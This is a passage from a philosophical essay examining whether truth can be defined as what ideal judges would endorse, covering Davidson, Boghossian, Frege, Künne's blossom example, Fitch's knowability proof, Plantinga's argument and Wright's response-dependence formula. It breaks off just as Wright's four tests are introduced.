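For some claims, we can describe ideal conditions without relying on truth and still guarantee a correct verdict. For example, a judge can multiply 43 by 47 using the rules she learned at school, and we can describe each step as a permitted move with digits. She gets 2,021, and mathematicians can prove that the rules always give the right product. But the guarantee comes from that proof, which is itself arithmetic about products. No comparable proof connects the contents of an archive with who started a fire.

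In the example of the forged accusation that Nero started the fire of Rome, suppose that the evidence of his innocence and every sign of the forgery have perished. The judges spend their 1,000 hours with the remaining records and endorse the claim that Nero started the fire, as they would after 10,000 hours. The claim is then true by the formula, and it follows from the equivalence schema that Nero started it. He would be guilty because the forger was skilful and the evidence of his innocence was lost.

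The judges could be more cautious and endorse nothing on the word of one ancient author, but any standard short of certainty would still let them endorse some false claims. Suppose a warehouse held 1,000 jars of beans. A machine put an even number of beans into 999 of them and an odd number into the remaining one, chosen at random. The warehouse has burned down, and no trace is left of which jar was the odd one. The judges know all this. For each jar, the probability that it held an even number is 0.999. If that is enough for endorsement, they endorse the claim about every jar, and the formula makes all 1,000 claims true, although one jar held an odd number. A stricter standard fails in the same way if there are more jars, because with *N* jars the probability is 1 − 1/*N*, which passes any standard short of certainty once *N* is large enough. If the judges insist on certainty, they will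 endorse neither answer for any jar, and very little else outside mathematics.

A defender of the definition will want to give the judges more than the surviving records. The judges should have watched the machine fill the jars and been in Rome on the night of the fire. They also need a perfect memory, the ability to see through any disguise, and enough attention to watch the whole city at once. Each addition prevents some mistakes but makes the judges less like people.

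The American philosopher Donald Davidson turned this into a dilemma. In a 1990 passage that Lafont quotes, he suspected that the conditions for ideal justification, if anyone spelled them out, would either allow for error or be "so ideal as to make no use of the intended connection with human abilities". If they allow for error, the definition makes some false claims true, as with the forged text. If they exclude error by giving the judges superhuman powers, the verdicts may all be right, but it is unclear why anyone should think of them as an idealised version of human judgment. A comparison that Boghossian uses for a different purpose fits this case. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but nobody concludes that tortoises can overtake hares.

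The loss of the connection matters because people turned to judges out of a worry that, if truth were a match between belief and world, nobody could check it. Volpe, in *Realism and the Epistemic Accessibility of Correspondence Truth*, argues that every epistemic theory that falls short of strict verificationism makes truth no easier to reach than the correspondence theory does. Lafont says much the same of Peirce's ultimate opinion, which she finds as inaccessible as the "reality in itself" that defenders of correspondence appeal to. This removes the advantage that a definition with superhuman judges was supposed to have over the correspondence theory, though it does not prove the definition false.

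Davidson wrote that one "suspects" this outcome, but he did not claim to have shown that every description leads to it. Putnam's example of the chair looks like the best case for finding one that doesn't. The judge stands in the study in daylight, sober and with good eyesight, all of which is within ordinary human powers. She can still be wrong if a stage designer has left a painted cardboard chair by the desk. Requiring her to sit on it would rule out a cardboard chair, but the question is whether such additions ever end.

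### The magpie and the currawong

Boghossian argues that they do not. His target is a theory of meaning rather than of truth. On this theory, a man called Neil means *horse* by "horse" because he is disposed to apply the word only to horses when conditions are optimal. Writing O for the optimal conditions and R for a concept, the theory requires that

O → (if Neil judges that *x* is R, then *x* is R).

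The theorist must describe the ideal conditions, O, so that they exclude error. She must also do so without semantic or intentional terms, so she can't mention meaning, truth or the content of anyone's beliefs. Boghossian thinks nobody can do both.

Boghossian begins with properties such as shape. If a property is wholly objective, its nature doesn't depend on anyone's abilities or judgments, so we should not expect any conditions to make a person infallible about it. Pain is different, because a person in suitable circumstances plausibly cannot be wrong about her own pain. Boghossian recognises that this will not persuade a philosopher who doubts that any properties are wholly objective, so he adds an argument meant to work for every concept.

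Suppose that Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks "magpie". He may think so because he believes that magpies look like that, that there are no other birds nearby, or even that the Pope said this bird is a magpie and the Pope is always right. Given suitable background beliefs, almost anything can lead a person to believe almost anything. Optimal conditions would therefore have to exclude every combination of beliefs that could lead Neil to mistake a currawong for a magpie, and there is no end to these combinations. To exclude them without using semantic or intentional terms, the theorist would need to know, in purely physical or biological terms, what it is to have a belief with a particular content, which is what the theory of meaning was supposed to explain.

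A defender of the approval formula is in a slightly better position. She wants to define truth, not meaning, so she may talk about Neil's beliefs as long as she doesn't call them true or false. She can say that he must not believe that all the birds nearby are magpies, must not trust the Pope about birds, and so on. But she cannot finish the list. If she ends it with "and no other belief that would mislead him", she relies on truth, because to mislead someone is to lead him to a false belief.

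Requiring that all Neil's background beliefs be true would also use the notion she is defining, and it would not be enough. He may correctly believe that nearly all the black-and-white birds in a park are magpies, and for that reason mistake the one currawong there for a magpie. Taking away all his background beliefs would be worse, since he would no longer know what magpies look like.

Some philosophers think Boghossian's argument can be answered. Podlaskowski (2010), in *Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism*, suggests that the content of a thought depends on a whole network of dispositions rather than on a single one. Neil may be disposed to apply "magpie" to certain birds, but also to infer that there are magpies about when he finds their droppings. On this view, one belief affects another because the underlying dispositions are related, and the theorist does not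 have to list all the beliefs that Neil must lack. This may help a theory of meaning, but it does not help the approval formula, because in Podlaskowski's account people still exercise these dispositions "under appropriate conditions", and he says he takes no view on the best theory of those conditions.

In an exchange with Miller, Weir sketches a behaviourist explanation of the difference between how people apply a term and how they ought to apply it. If such an explanation succeeded, the defender could borrow its notion of correct use. She would still have to show that that notion does not depend on which claims are true.

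### Frege's circle

Even a perfect description of the conditions would leave the judge's attitude to explain, and Gottlob Frege thought that any definition of truth must fail, whatever it says about judges. In his essay "The Thought" (1918) he first considered the view that an idea is true if it agrees with something real in a certain respect. To find out whether an idea is true, one would have to ask whether it is true that the idea and the reality agree in that respect, which is another question about truth. He then extended the argument to every definition. Applied to the approval formula, it goes as follows:

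1. Suppose that a claim is true if and only if it has the mark M, for example that ideal judges would endorse it.
2. To decide whether *p* is true, one must decide whether *p* has M.
3. To decide that is to decide whether it is *true* that *p* has M.
4. By the definition, one must then decide whether the claim that *p* has M itself has M, and so on.

Frege concluded that the content of the word "true" is probably unique and indefinable.

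The argument applies only to truth. Someone who defines an even number as one divisible by two can also ask whether it is true that 14 is divisible by two, but that question does not contain the word "even", so the argument does not affect the definition of "even". When one defines truth, the word being defined seems to reappear whenever one asks anything.

As an argument about how many questions a person must answer, though, it fails, and a remark from the same essay shows why. Frege noted that "I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "It is true that I smell the scent of violets". If so, someone who has found out whether *p* has M has also found out whether it is true that *p* has M. Step 3 does not give her a further task. (This is the same answer as the one the physicist could give to Brentano's regress about protons.)

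Frege's regress argument cannot rule out every definition of every truth predicate. Suppose a language contains only the sentences "Snow is white" and "Coal is white". We can define truth for this language by saying that a sentence is true if and only if either it is "Snow is white" and snow is white, or it is "Coal is white" and coal is white. To apply the definition, we look at snow or coal, so no regress begins. The logician Alfred Tarski found a way to define truth for certain languages with infinitely many sentences, by showing how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts. But as Davidson (1996) remarks in *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth*, Tarski did not say what his definitions for different languages have in common. Davidson adds that Tarski proved, on some plausible assumptions, that no single definition can cover all languages. Davidson therefore accepts Frege's conclusion,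 though not because of the regress.

Frege's argument may be stronger if it concerns understanding. He described judging as acknowledging the truth of a thought. On that view, anyone who considers whether *p* has M, and decides that it does, is already treating something as true. A definition of truth therefore cannot teach her what truth is, because she must already understand it to use the definition. This is a serious difficulty if judging requires the concept of truth, but it is not clear that it does. A small child can wonder whether there is any milk left, look in the jug and decide that there is, before she can think about claims or ask whether they are true. The defender can say that ideal judges believe *p* in the way the child believes that there is milk. But Frege shows that the defender may not describe their attitude as recognising that *p* is true.

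### What looks red

In the same year as Boghossian's paper on rules, he and David Velleman raised a similar difficulty about colour. Many philosophers have held that a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal light. But to look red is, it seems, to look as if it *is* red. If being red consists in looking red, then a tomato that looks red looks as if it looks red, which means it looks as if it looks as if it looks red, and so on, without a colour ever being specified. The matching definition of "green" has exactly the same form, so a person who did not already know what it is for something to look red could not learn from these definitions how red differs from green. It also becomes mysterious what people learn about a tomato from their experience of it.

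The approval formula faces the same problem if endorsing a claim means taking it to be true. If we replace "true" with its definition, the judges take the claim about the beans to be one that ideal judges would take to be true. "True" appears again, and however often we replace it, no one has to form a belief about the beans themselves. A defender can avoid this by starting from the judges' belief that the number of beans is even, because the content of that belief mentions neither truth nor judges. A similar reply is harder to find for colour. "This looks red" seems to have no content that the definition could use without circularity, unless "red" there means a quality of the experience rather than a property of tomatoes.

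The defender could likewise define endorsement as a quality of the judge's state of mind, perhaps a feeling of conviction. That would avoid relying on truth. But people also feel conviction about their prejudices, so the ideal conditions would have to guarantee that judges feel it only about the right claims, which brings back every difficulty about describing those conditions. The comparison with red therefore counts against one version of the formula, and a defender who starts from belief can avoid this objection if she can explain belief without relying on truth.

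### Primitive justification, interdependence and useful circles

A defender who cannot explain justification without truth might avoid the circle by leaving justification undefined. People learn what a good reason is from examples. A teacher marks some proofs as sound and others as faulty, and eventually the pupil can tell them apart without a definition. Brentano likewise held that we learn what self-evidence is from examples, not from a definition.

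This works best in mathematics, where a pupil can check a proof line by line, and a properly checked proof still justifies its conclusion whatever the pupil learns later. Elsewhere, good reasons can turn out to support falsehoods, so the defender needs *ideal* justification. If one careful laboratory relies on ink and another on radiocarbon, she must say which is closer to that ideal. If justification is primitive, she can say only that one of them has better reasons. She cannot add that better reasons are those that more often lead to the truth, which is what most people would say and which explains why they care about having good reasons.

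Davidson gives another reason to doubt that an explanation of truth can stop at justification. In the *Theaetetus*, Plato tried to define knowledge as true belief accompanied by an account that justifies it. On Davidson's reading, Plato admitted defeat over the justifying account, and philosophers have had trouble with it ever since. Davidson suspects that nobody can state sharply, in clearer terms, how causes and reasons combine to justify a belief. Justification could be left undefined as a primitive notion, but explaining truth in terms of it is supposed to take us from something obscure to something clearer, and it isn't obvious that it does.

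Putnam thought that truth and rational acceptability explain each other, so he did not try to make either more basic. By 1990 he put the connection very cautiously. Wright quotes him as denying only that we have "a notion of truth that totally outruns the possibility of justification", and thinks that Putnam had by then found no exact formulation that satisfied him. Davidson's general advice seems to support this approach, since he thinks that philosophers learn more by relating basic concepts such as truth, belief and cause to one another than by trying to define them in simpler terms. But he also rejects theories that limit truth to what people could establish under ideal conditions, so his advice does not settle how these concepts are related.

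Someone who takes this line gives up the reductive definition and has to show that something interesting remains. Realists also believe that truth and justification are connected, since they think good evidence usually points to the truth. Wright finds a real disagreement over whether a theory could be ideal by every standard people use and still be false. The metaphysical realist whom Putnam opposed says it could, but on Wright's moderate version of Putnam's view it could not, because it is part of the concept of truth that each claim has constructively describable conditions under which belief and truth would coincide. That is a substantial thesis, and a person can hold it without defining truth. But it requires both the constructive descriptions and a guarantee that verdicts reached under those conditions are right, so the cardboard chair and the currawong are as much a problem for it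 as for the definition.

The last reply accepts the circle and claims that it is informative. Some circles are. Newton's second law,

force = mass × acceleration,

does not define force or mass for someone who has neither notion. Still, the law has consequences that she could check. If she ties two identical trolleys together and gives them the same push that she gave to one, they will gain speed half as fast. She needs a ruler and a clock for this, and no definition of force. The law is informative because it connects the two difficult notions with something that she can measure separately.

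The approval formula can be informative in the same way, but only to the extent that it describes the judges independently. "*p* is true if and only if judges who are certain to be right about *p* would endorse it" has no consequences that anyone could dispute. A version restricted to furniture might be that there is a chair in the study if and only if a judge with no false background beliefs, who looked around in good light and tried to sit down, would believe that there is one. This still mentions falsehood, so it cannot be a reductive definition, but it implies that the study does not contain a chair that nobody could see or touch. Few people will object to that. But a defender who makes a similar claim about every subject is committed to the view that suitably placed judges would endorse every truth, and a single truth they would not endorse would refute her.

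## Are there truths that no ideal judge could endorse?

Even if somebody could describe the ideal conditions without relying on truth, the approval formula would fail if there were a truth that judges in those conditions would not endorse. Facts that left no trace are the obvious candidates. Künne imagines someone walking alone on a stormy spring day who admires a tree full of blossoms just before a gust of wind carries some of them off. Nobody counted the blossoms before the gust, and nobody will ever be justified in believing that the tree had any particular number of them. Someone could still guess that there were 99 and be right.

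The number alone does not refute the formula. Somebody could have stopped to count, and a careful counter would have concluded that there were 99 blossoms. Only the blossoms would have determined her verdict, as with the burnt jar of beans, but the verdict would have been correct. Künne's counterexample is therefore a longer claim:

The tree had 99 blossoms, but nobody is ever justified in believing that it had 99.

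If the guess is right, this claim is true, but an ideal judge could not endorse it. To do so, she would have to be justified in believing that the tree had 99 blossoms. That would make the rest of the claim, that nobody is justified in believing this, false, and an ideal judge would notice the conflict. Better eyesight or more time would not help her, because the claim becomes false as soon as anybody succeeds in counting. According to *Wahrheiten, die niemand kennen kann* (Keil 2005), Künne calls this his argument from the "blind spots" in the field of justification.

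Nobody can identify a truth of this kind, but we can know that one exists. Suppose we know that the tree had at most 10,000 blossoms. Replacing "99" in Künne's claim with each number from 0 to 10,000 gives 10,001 claims. Exactly one of them is true, and ideal judges would endorse none of them.

### Fitch's proof

The logician Frederic Fitch published a more general argument in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), he had it from an anonymous referee in 1945, and only in 2005 did scholars discover that the referee was Alonzo Church. The argument starts from the premise that it is possible to know any truth, and concludes that for every truth there is somebody who, at some time, actually knows it. It uses these symbols:

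- ¬*p* means "not *p*", *p* ∧ *q* means "*p* and *q*", and *p* → *q* means "if *p*, then *q*".
- ∀*p* means "for every claim *p*".
- K*p* means "somebody, at some time, knows that *p*".
- ◇*p* means "it is possible that *p*", and □*p* means "it is necessary that *p*".

The premise is then ∀*p* (*p* → ◇K*p*), and the conclusion is ∀*p* (*p* → K*p*). Fitch supposes that some truth *p* is never known, so that *p* ∧ ¬K*p*, and asks whether anybody could know this conjunction.

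| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | Suppose that somebody knows it. |
| 2 | K*p* ∧ K¬K*p* | Anyone who knows "*p* and *q*" knows *p* and knows *q*. |
| 3 | K*p* ∧ ¬K*p* | People can know only what is so, so K¬K*p* implies ¬K*p*. |
| 4 | ¬K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | Line 3 is a contradiction, so the supposition in line 1 is false. |
| 5 | □¬K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | The proof of line 4 relied on no facts about the world, so line 4 is necessary. |
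| 6 | ¬◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | What is necessarily not so is not possible. |
| 7 | (*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) → ◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | This is the premise, applied to *p* ∧ ¬K*p*. |
| 8 | ¬(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | This follows from lines 6 and 7. |
| 9 | *p* → K*p* | This follows from line 8 in classical logic. |

Since *p* could be any claim, the conclusion follows. It implies that somebody at some time knows how many blossoms there were in Künne's story, but in the story nobody ever knows this.

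Timothy Williamson thinks the result is no paradox, only an "embarrassment" to theories whose proponents had overlooked a simple counterexample. Others think something must be wrong with a proof that "people could know every truth" implies "people do know every truth", because the first claim seems much more modest.

### Who is committed to the premise?

On van der Schaar's reading of Brentano, a judgment is true if somebody could make it with self-evidence. A self-evident judgment is knowledge, so this version requires Fitch's premise, as does Husserl's equivalence between truth and possible self-evidence. Superassertibility requires an accessible state of information that warrants each truth, so the same problem arises with "has a warrant for" in place of "knows". Peirce's fated opinion faces a difficulty even without a proof, because if all who investigate are bound to reach the truth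 in the end, somebody will eventually know how many blossoms were on the tree.

The conditional version, that a claim is true if judges in ideal conditions *would* endorse it, does not by itself imply that people can know every truth. Wright shows that this conclusion also requires assuming that beliefs formed in ideal conditions amount to knowledge and that people can always get into those conditions. Without the second assumption, I might never be able to reach the conditions in which I would know a certain claim.

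This protects the conditional version from Fitch's proof but not from his example. Take any truth *p* that nobody ever rationally believes, and consider the claim

*p*, and nobody ever rationally believes that *p*.

Ideal judges are rational, so if they endorsed the claim "*p*, but nobody ever rationally believes *p*", they would rationally believe *p*, and the claim would be false. But according to the formula that a claim is true if and only if ideal judges would endorse it, they endorse nothing false. They therefore would not endorse this claim, and the formula implies that it is not true. It follows that every truth is rationally believed by somebody at some time. A defender of the formula therefore cannot avoid the problem by no longer mentioning knowledge. *The Paradox of Knowability and Epistemic Theories of Truth* accepts both Fitch's argument and Künne's as sound objections to a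 range of epistemic accounts, and proposes a modified constraint on truth instead of a definition.

### Suppose that conditions are not ideal

Another awkward claim, which already caused problems for Putnam, is that conditions are not ideal (¬Q, where Q is "ideal conditions obtain"). Judges in ideal conditions would notice that the conditions were ideal, so they would not endorse ¬Q. The formula then implies that ¬Q is not true, and Q follows by the equivalence schema.

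The argument assumes that the judges can recognise their own situation. Putnam's remarks about frictionless planes give some reason to doubt this, since he thought people could never be certain they had come close enough to ideal conditions. But dropping the assumption does not help. Suppose the judges could not tell whether conditions were ideal, and so endorsed neither Q nor ¬Q. By the formula neither would be true, and by the schema conditions would be both ideal and not ideal. The only other possibility is that judges in ideal conditions would mistakenly believe conditions were not ideal. That would avoid the contradiction, but the judges would then endorse a falsehood in conditions that were supposed to prevent such errors.

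Plantinga's own argument, from an address of 1982, reaches a stronger conclusion without that assumption about the judges. Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, reconstruct it in thirteen lines, of which the main steps are these:

1. By the formula, Q if and only if judges would believe Q if conditions were ideal.
2. Suppose Q. Then line 1 implies that the judges would believe Q if conditions were ideal. Conditions are ideal, so the judges do believe Q.
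3. So if Q, then the judges believe Q. This follows from the formula alone, and a definition of truth should hold necessarily, so line 3 holds necessarily too.
4. So if conditions were ideal, the judges would believe Q.
5. So, by line 1, Q.

Here the formula itself implies that ideal judges would recognise their situation. Since each step rests only on the formula, Q is necessarily true. Plantinga concluded that the only sensible way to hold an epistemic theory of truth is to believe in God, because no human community is necessarily in an ideal position to judge.

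Wright finds a flaw by applying the same argument to the seemingly obvious principle that a claim is true if and only if an omniscient being would believe it if there were one. If we put "There is an omniscient being" in place of Q, Plantinga's steps prove that such a being exists, which should not be so easy to prove. Wright thinks the principle was badly stated, because an omniscient being would believe whatever would be true *if that being existed*, and its existence might change what is true.

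### A more general mistake

Shope (1978) had already described the mistake in general terms in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. Philosophers often define a statement by a conditional of the form "if *a* were to happen, *b* would happen", and forget that *a* might change whether the statement is true. Suppose someone defines "the baby is asleep" as "if a nurse switched on the lamp, she would see the baby sleeping". This definition is wrong for any sleeping baby whom the lamp would wake.

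Brogaard and Salerno give an example from the theory of knowledge. According to one theory, a person's justified belief is knowledge unless some truth would destroy her justification if she had good reason to believe that truth. Suppose that it is raining in Oslo and that Mary, who has given no thought to Oslo, knows that she does not believe it is raining there. If she justifiably believed that it was raining, she would not be justified in thinking that she lacked that belief. The theory therefore implies that she does not know she lacks the belief, although she plainly does know this. Fitch had a similar worry in 1963, when he published his proof to protect a definition of value. On that definition, something is valuable to a person if there is some truth such that she would want the thing if she knew that truth. A truth that nobody could know makes this definition useless.

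A defender might avoid the mistake by following Putnam and giving each claim its own ideal conditions. Plantinga's argument assumes that one set of conditions is ideal for judging everything, including whether those conditions obtain. If each claim has its own conditions, those for judging whether there is a chair in the study need not be the same as those for judging whether the light is good. Wright doubts that they always differ. Someone in the study with good eyesight, daylight and a clear head seems well placed to judge that she is in those very conditions.

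Brogaard and Salerno settle the matter with another claim:

Conditions are ideal for settling whether some claim or other is true.

The claim "Conditions are ideal for settling some claim or other" is true whenever conditions are ideal for settling it. Plantinga's steps then work as before and imply that the claim is necessarily true. Ideal conditions include a suitably placed judge, so there would have to be judges in every possible world, and a universe in which life never began would be impossible.

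A defender might object to the step from "necessarily, if Q, then the judges believe Q" to "if Q were so, the judges would believe Q". On some accounts of "would", this step can fail when Q is impossible. But Brogaard and Salerno point out that conditions are often good enough to settle the claim displayed above, so ideal conditions for settling it are possible. The objection would also be risky for the formula in general, because if ideal conditions were impossible and every statement about what would happen in them were true, ideal judges would endorse every claim and its negation.

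### Changing the logic

Fitch's last step, from ¬(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) to *p* → K*p*, requires classical logic. Intuitionists do not accept the inference from ¬¬*p* to *p*, so from line 8 they can derive only

*p* → ¬¬K*p*.

In 1982 Williamson suggested that a defender of an epistemic theory could treat Fitch's argument as a reason to adopt intuitionistic logic. She could then say both that no truth is unknown and that not every truth is known. In classical logic these statements contradict each other, but Williamson later showed that intuitionistic logic allows both.

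Dummett accepted the remaining conditional, *p* → ¬¬K*p*, as the best statement of his own view. From it an intuitionist can derive ¬K*p* → ¬*p*: if nobody ever knows that *p*, then it is not so that *p*. This is a problem because nobody ever knows how many blossoms the tree had, so it would follow that it did not have 98, 99, 100 or any other number. An intuitionist can reply that we have no right to assert that nobody *ever* knows the number without showing that nobody could find it out. But the wind has scattered the blossoms and nobody counted them, so it is hard to see what more one would need to show.

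Intuitionistic logic also does nothing about Plantinga's argument. Brogaard and Salerno's reconstruction uses only steps that an intuitionist accepts.

J. C. Beall proposed a more radical change, to a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other claim. He argues that there are true contradictions about knowledge anyway, citing sentences like "Nobody knows this sentence." If somebody knew it, it would be true, so nobody would know it. Therefore nobody knows it. But we have just proved that, so somebody does know it. Applied to the tree, his reply implies that somebody could both know and not know that it had 99 blossoms. A sentence that refers to itself is strange enough to make people consider such a possibility, but a claim about the number of blossoms is not.

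### Excusing some truths

Neil Tennant keeps the logic and restricts the premise. He calls a claim Cartesian if supposing that somebody knows it does not lead to a contradiction, and he requires only that Cartesian truths be knowable. Lines 1 to 3 of Fitch's proof show that *p* ∧ ¬K*p* is not Cartesian, so line 7 is no longer available.

Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig object that the only reason for this restriction is that it blocks the proof. Tennant replies that philosophers often restrict a principle to avoid trivial exceptions, and that the interesting disagreement with realists is over whether some truths are beyond our reach because of their subject matter, such as a remote region of space. Realists think there are such truths, but Fitch's logical trick does not show that there are any. This is a fair answer if Tennant's principle is a thesis about knowledge. It is less satisfactory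 if the principle is meant to define truth, because a definition must also cover truths that are not Cartesian, and the restricted principle does not explain what it is for them to be true.

Williamson argues that the restriction does not even prevent the contradiction. Suppose there is a fragment of Roman pottery at a certain spot, but nobody ever finds out. Let *p* be the claim that it is there, and let *n* be the number of books on Williamson's desk, say 13. Consider

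*p*, and if anyone ever knows that *p*, then *n* is even.

Logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, so this claim is true. If it is Cartesian, somebody could know it. In that situation somebody would know that *p*, so *n* would be even. So *n* could be even, and since *n* is a particular number, it is even if it could be. One can argue in the same way, with "odd" in place of "even", that *n* is odd. Tennant answers that if *n* is 13, nobody could consistently know the version with "even", because it would follow that 13 is even. That version is therefore not Cartesian. He seems right if contradicting arithmetic counts as being inconsistent.

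Dummett proposed a different restriction in 2001. He requires knowability only of what he calls basic statements and explains the truth of the rest by their structure. "*p* and *q*" is true if *p* is true and *q* is true, for example, whether or not anyone could know both together. Künne's claim about the tree is then harmless: it had 99 blossoms, which somebody could have known, and nobody is ever justified in believing that it had. This looks more like a definition than Tennant's principle does, because it says something about every claim. But Dummett has to decide whether "somebody knows that *p*" is basic. Suppose it is, and that whatever people know, somebody knows that they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what follows from Dummett's principle that a basic statement is true if and only if it is possible to know it:

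1. Suppose *p*, although nobody knows that *p*.
2. By the principle, it is possible that somebody knows that *p*.
3. So it is possible that somebody knows that somebody knows that *p*.
4. By the principle again, applied to "somebody knows that *p*", somebody does know that *p*, which contradicts line 1.

Dummett could object to what "possible" means in this argument. In the ordinary sense, it is possible for someone to know that the tree had 98 blossoms, because it might have had 98 and somebody might have counted them, but that does not make it true that it had 98. Alvarado Marambio's formula for Putnam's view, that a claim is true if and only if some possible world contains a conclusive verification of it, has the same defect if "possible world" includes worlds with different trees. The defender needs judges in other possible worlds who judge how things are in the actual world.

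### Judging our world from another

Dorothy Edgington's 1985 reply to Fitch uses such judges. She distinguishes the situation *in* which a person knows something from the situation the knowledge is *about*. For example, someone who keeps a bad tooth can know that having it out would have hurt. Edgington therefore replaces Fitch's premise with the principle that if *p* is actually so, then it is possible to know that *p* is actually so. "Actually" refers to our situation, even when the knower is in another.

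If the walker had stopped and counted 99 blossoms, she could have thought, "If I had walked on, there would still have been 99, and nobody would ever have known." In her situation somebody knows the number, so there is no contradiction. Künne's claim describes what she knows about the situation in which she walks on.

It is not obvious that she would be thinking about *our* situation. She might have walked on in countless ways, and in some of them a second walker comes along and counts. She cannot pick out our situation by saying "the actual situation", because when she uses that phrase it refers to her own. She also cannot perceive our situation or receive any signal from it. Williamson raised this problem in 1987. Edgington later limited her defence to knowers who share the relevant history with our world, as the walker does until she stops. This makes the reply more plausible for the tree,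 but the history of a lifeless universe contains no moment at which a judge could have paused.

Williamson also objects that Edgington's principle covers too little. If the tree actually had 99 blossoms, it is true in every situation that the tree *actually* had 99, because "actually" always refers to our own situation. Her principle therefore concerns only necessary truths, but the claim that the tree had 99 blossoms could have been false.

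### Wright's conditional formula

Wright's repair of Putnam's account says only that if somebody judged *p* in good enough conditions, *p* would be true if and only if she believed it. Fitch's example does not refute this. Suppose that a judge in good conditions examines "*p*, and nobody ever rationally believes that *p*". If she finds that *p*, she believes it and knows that she does, so she rejects the rest of the claim. If she finds that not-*p*, she rejects the claim for that reason. Either way, the claim is false once she has examined it, and she does not believe it. The same is true of "conditions are not ideal".

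Wright accepts that the formula is then no longer an analysis. He compares it with a distinction that Rudolf Carnap drew for words such as "soluble". One might define a lump of sugar as soluble if and only if it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Carnap's alternative, a "reduction sentence", is that *if* someone puts the lump in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The reduction sentence is safer, but it implies nothing about a lump that stays dry. Wright's formula likewise implies nothing about the blossoms on a tree that nobody examined, and truths about such unexamined things are the ones for which we would most like an account of what truth is.

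Wright thinks the formula still rules out an important picture, in which the mind has contact only with its own sensations and must guess at their causes, like the prisoners in Plato's cave who see only shadows. On his own view, for each claim there are conditions, perhaps out of our reach, in which creatures like us would judge correctly whether it is true.

Williamson questioned whether any conditions are good enough to rule out error. Just as the best cyclist sometimes falls off under ordinary conditions, a good observer in good light may occasionally misjudge for no discoverable reason. Wright answers that the formula, like every rival in the same tradition, should then require only that belief and truth *usually* agree. That is a sensible thesis about perception, but if judges in the best conditions are right 999 times in 1,000, the formula does not determine which verdict is false.

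### Optimism and definition

These replies either restrict the approval formula, replace it or change the logic around it. Suppose that a defender, call her Vera, refuses them all and keeps the formula as her definition of truth. She also accepts the equivalence schema. From the two together she can infer

*p* if and only if ideal judges, under ideal conditions, would endorse *p*.

This statement does not contain the word "true". Her friend Tom explains truth traditionally, as correspondence to the facts, but he is very optimistic about inquiry. He accepts the statement as a thesis about what judges could find out, and believes it holds necessarily. He also accepts the schema, so he can infer the approval formula. Vera and Tom now accept the same statements about truth and judges, and disagree only about which one is the definition.

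Künne's claim about the tree is a counterexample to the optimistic thesis, so it is as much a problem for Vera as for Tom. She cannot dismiss it by saying she is free to define "true" as she likes. Even if she stipulates that only what ideal judges would endorse is "true", the tree still had 99 blossoms and nobody is ever justified in believing that it had. Under her definition, the claim that this is so is not "true", so she can keep the definition only by giving up the schema, and her word no longer means what other people mean by "true".

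Making the formula a definition doesn't give Vera an answer to sceptics either. A sceptic may wonder whether even ideal inquiry into the fire of Rome could lead to a false conclusion. Vera can reply that, by definition, it could not. The sceptic can then leave out the word "false" and ask whether ideal judges might conclude that Nero started the fire although he did not. To rule that out, Vera needs a reason to believe the optimistic thesis, and Tom could use any such reason equally well. Nor does her definition alone make the fire depend on anyone's mind. If Brogaard and Salerno are right that there would have to be judges in every possible world, that follows from the optimistic thesis rather than from Vera's definition, so Tom has to accept it too.

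The choice of definition does matter for what people want when they want the truth. Suppose a woman believes that her brother survived a shipwreck, and hopes that her belief is true. On Tom's account, she hopes that the facts are as she believes them to be. On the schema alone, she simply hopes that her brother survived. On Vera's account, she hopes that ideal judges would endorse the claim that he did.

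## Is a claim true because ideal judges approve it, or do they approve it because it is true?

Suppose Vera and Tom are right that uncounted blossoms and burnt jars don't stop truth and ideal approval from coinciding. They still disagree about which explains the other. Plato raised a similar question in his dialogue *Euthyphro*.

Euthyphro proposes that pious acts are the acts that all the gods love. Socrates grants that the gods love exactly the pious acts, but asks whether they love an act because it is pious or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro answers that they love it because it is pious, and Socrates shows that this answer defeats his proposal. If being pious were the same as being loved by the gods, the gods would love the act because they love it. Euthyphro has identified something that happens to pious acts but has not explained what makes them pious.

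Wright calls this a question about the "order of determination", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*. He calls the view that acts are pious because the gods love them "Euthyphronic", although Plato's Euthyphro abandons it. Vera needs the same order for truth, so that claims are true because ideal judges approve them. Even if truth and approval necessarily coincided, that would not establish this order, as Bolzano's remark about an omniscient God showed. If judges endorse the claim that the number of beans is even, and do so because the beans pair off with none left over, their endorsement is a sign that the claim is true but doesn't explain why it is true. Brandl's doubt about defining truth by self-evidence rested on the same point.

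### Properties that depend on responses

For some properties the Euthyphronic order, in which approval comes first, is clearly right. A hat is in fashion because enough people approve of it, and it need not have been fashionable beforehand. In 1989 Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts that work in roughly this way. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, gives the usual illustration: a thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. Anyone who has the concept of red is supposed to be able to know this a priori, without examining any red things. (The circularity of using "look red" to explain "red" is a separate problem.)

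Philosophers disagree about why such an equivalence holds. On an account that Johnston explored, redness is a disposition, like fragility. To be red is to have some feature or other that makes a thing look red to suitable viewers. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit propose instead that "red" may name a physical property, such as a way of reflecting light of different wavelengths. People use the word for that property because it causes things to look red to them, and they learn to discount appearances that would stop them from agreeing on one property. On this view, people's responses explain how "red" came to refer to the property, but they do not make anything red. Vera can model a definition of truth only on the dispositional account.

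Wright replaces looks with judgments, because he also wants to ask the question about morality, meaning and intention, where reactions such as nausea or amusement are too crude. His formula for red is:

If conditions are optimal, then *x* is red if and only if the observer judges that *x* is red.

The conditions come at the front, as in Wright's repair of Putnam's account, to avoid the mistake about the sleeping baby. By itself the formula is neutral. Good observers might be right about red things because their eyes detect a colour that is there anyway, or because their judgments settle what colour a thing has. Wright proposes four tests for deciding between these explanations:

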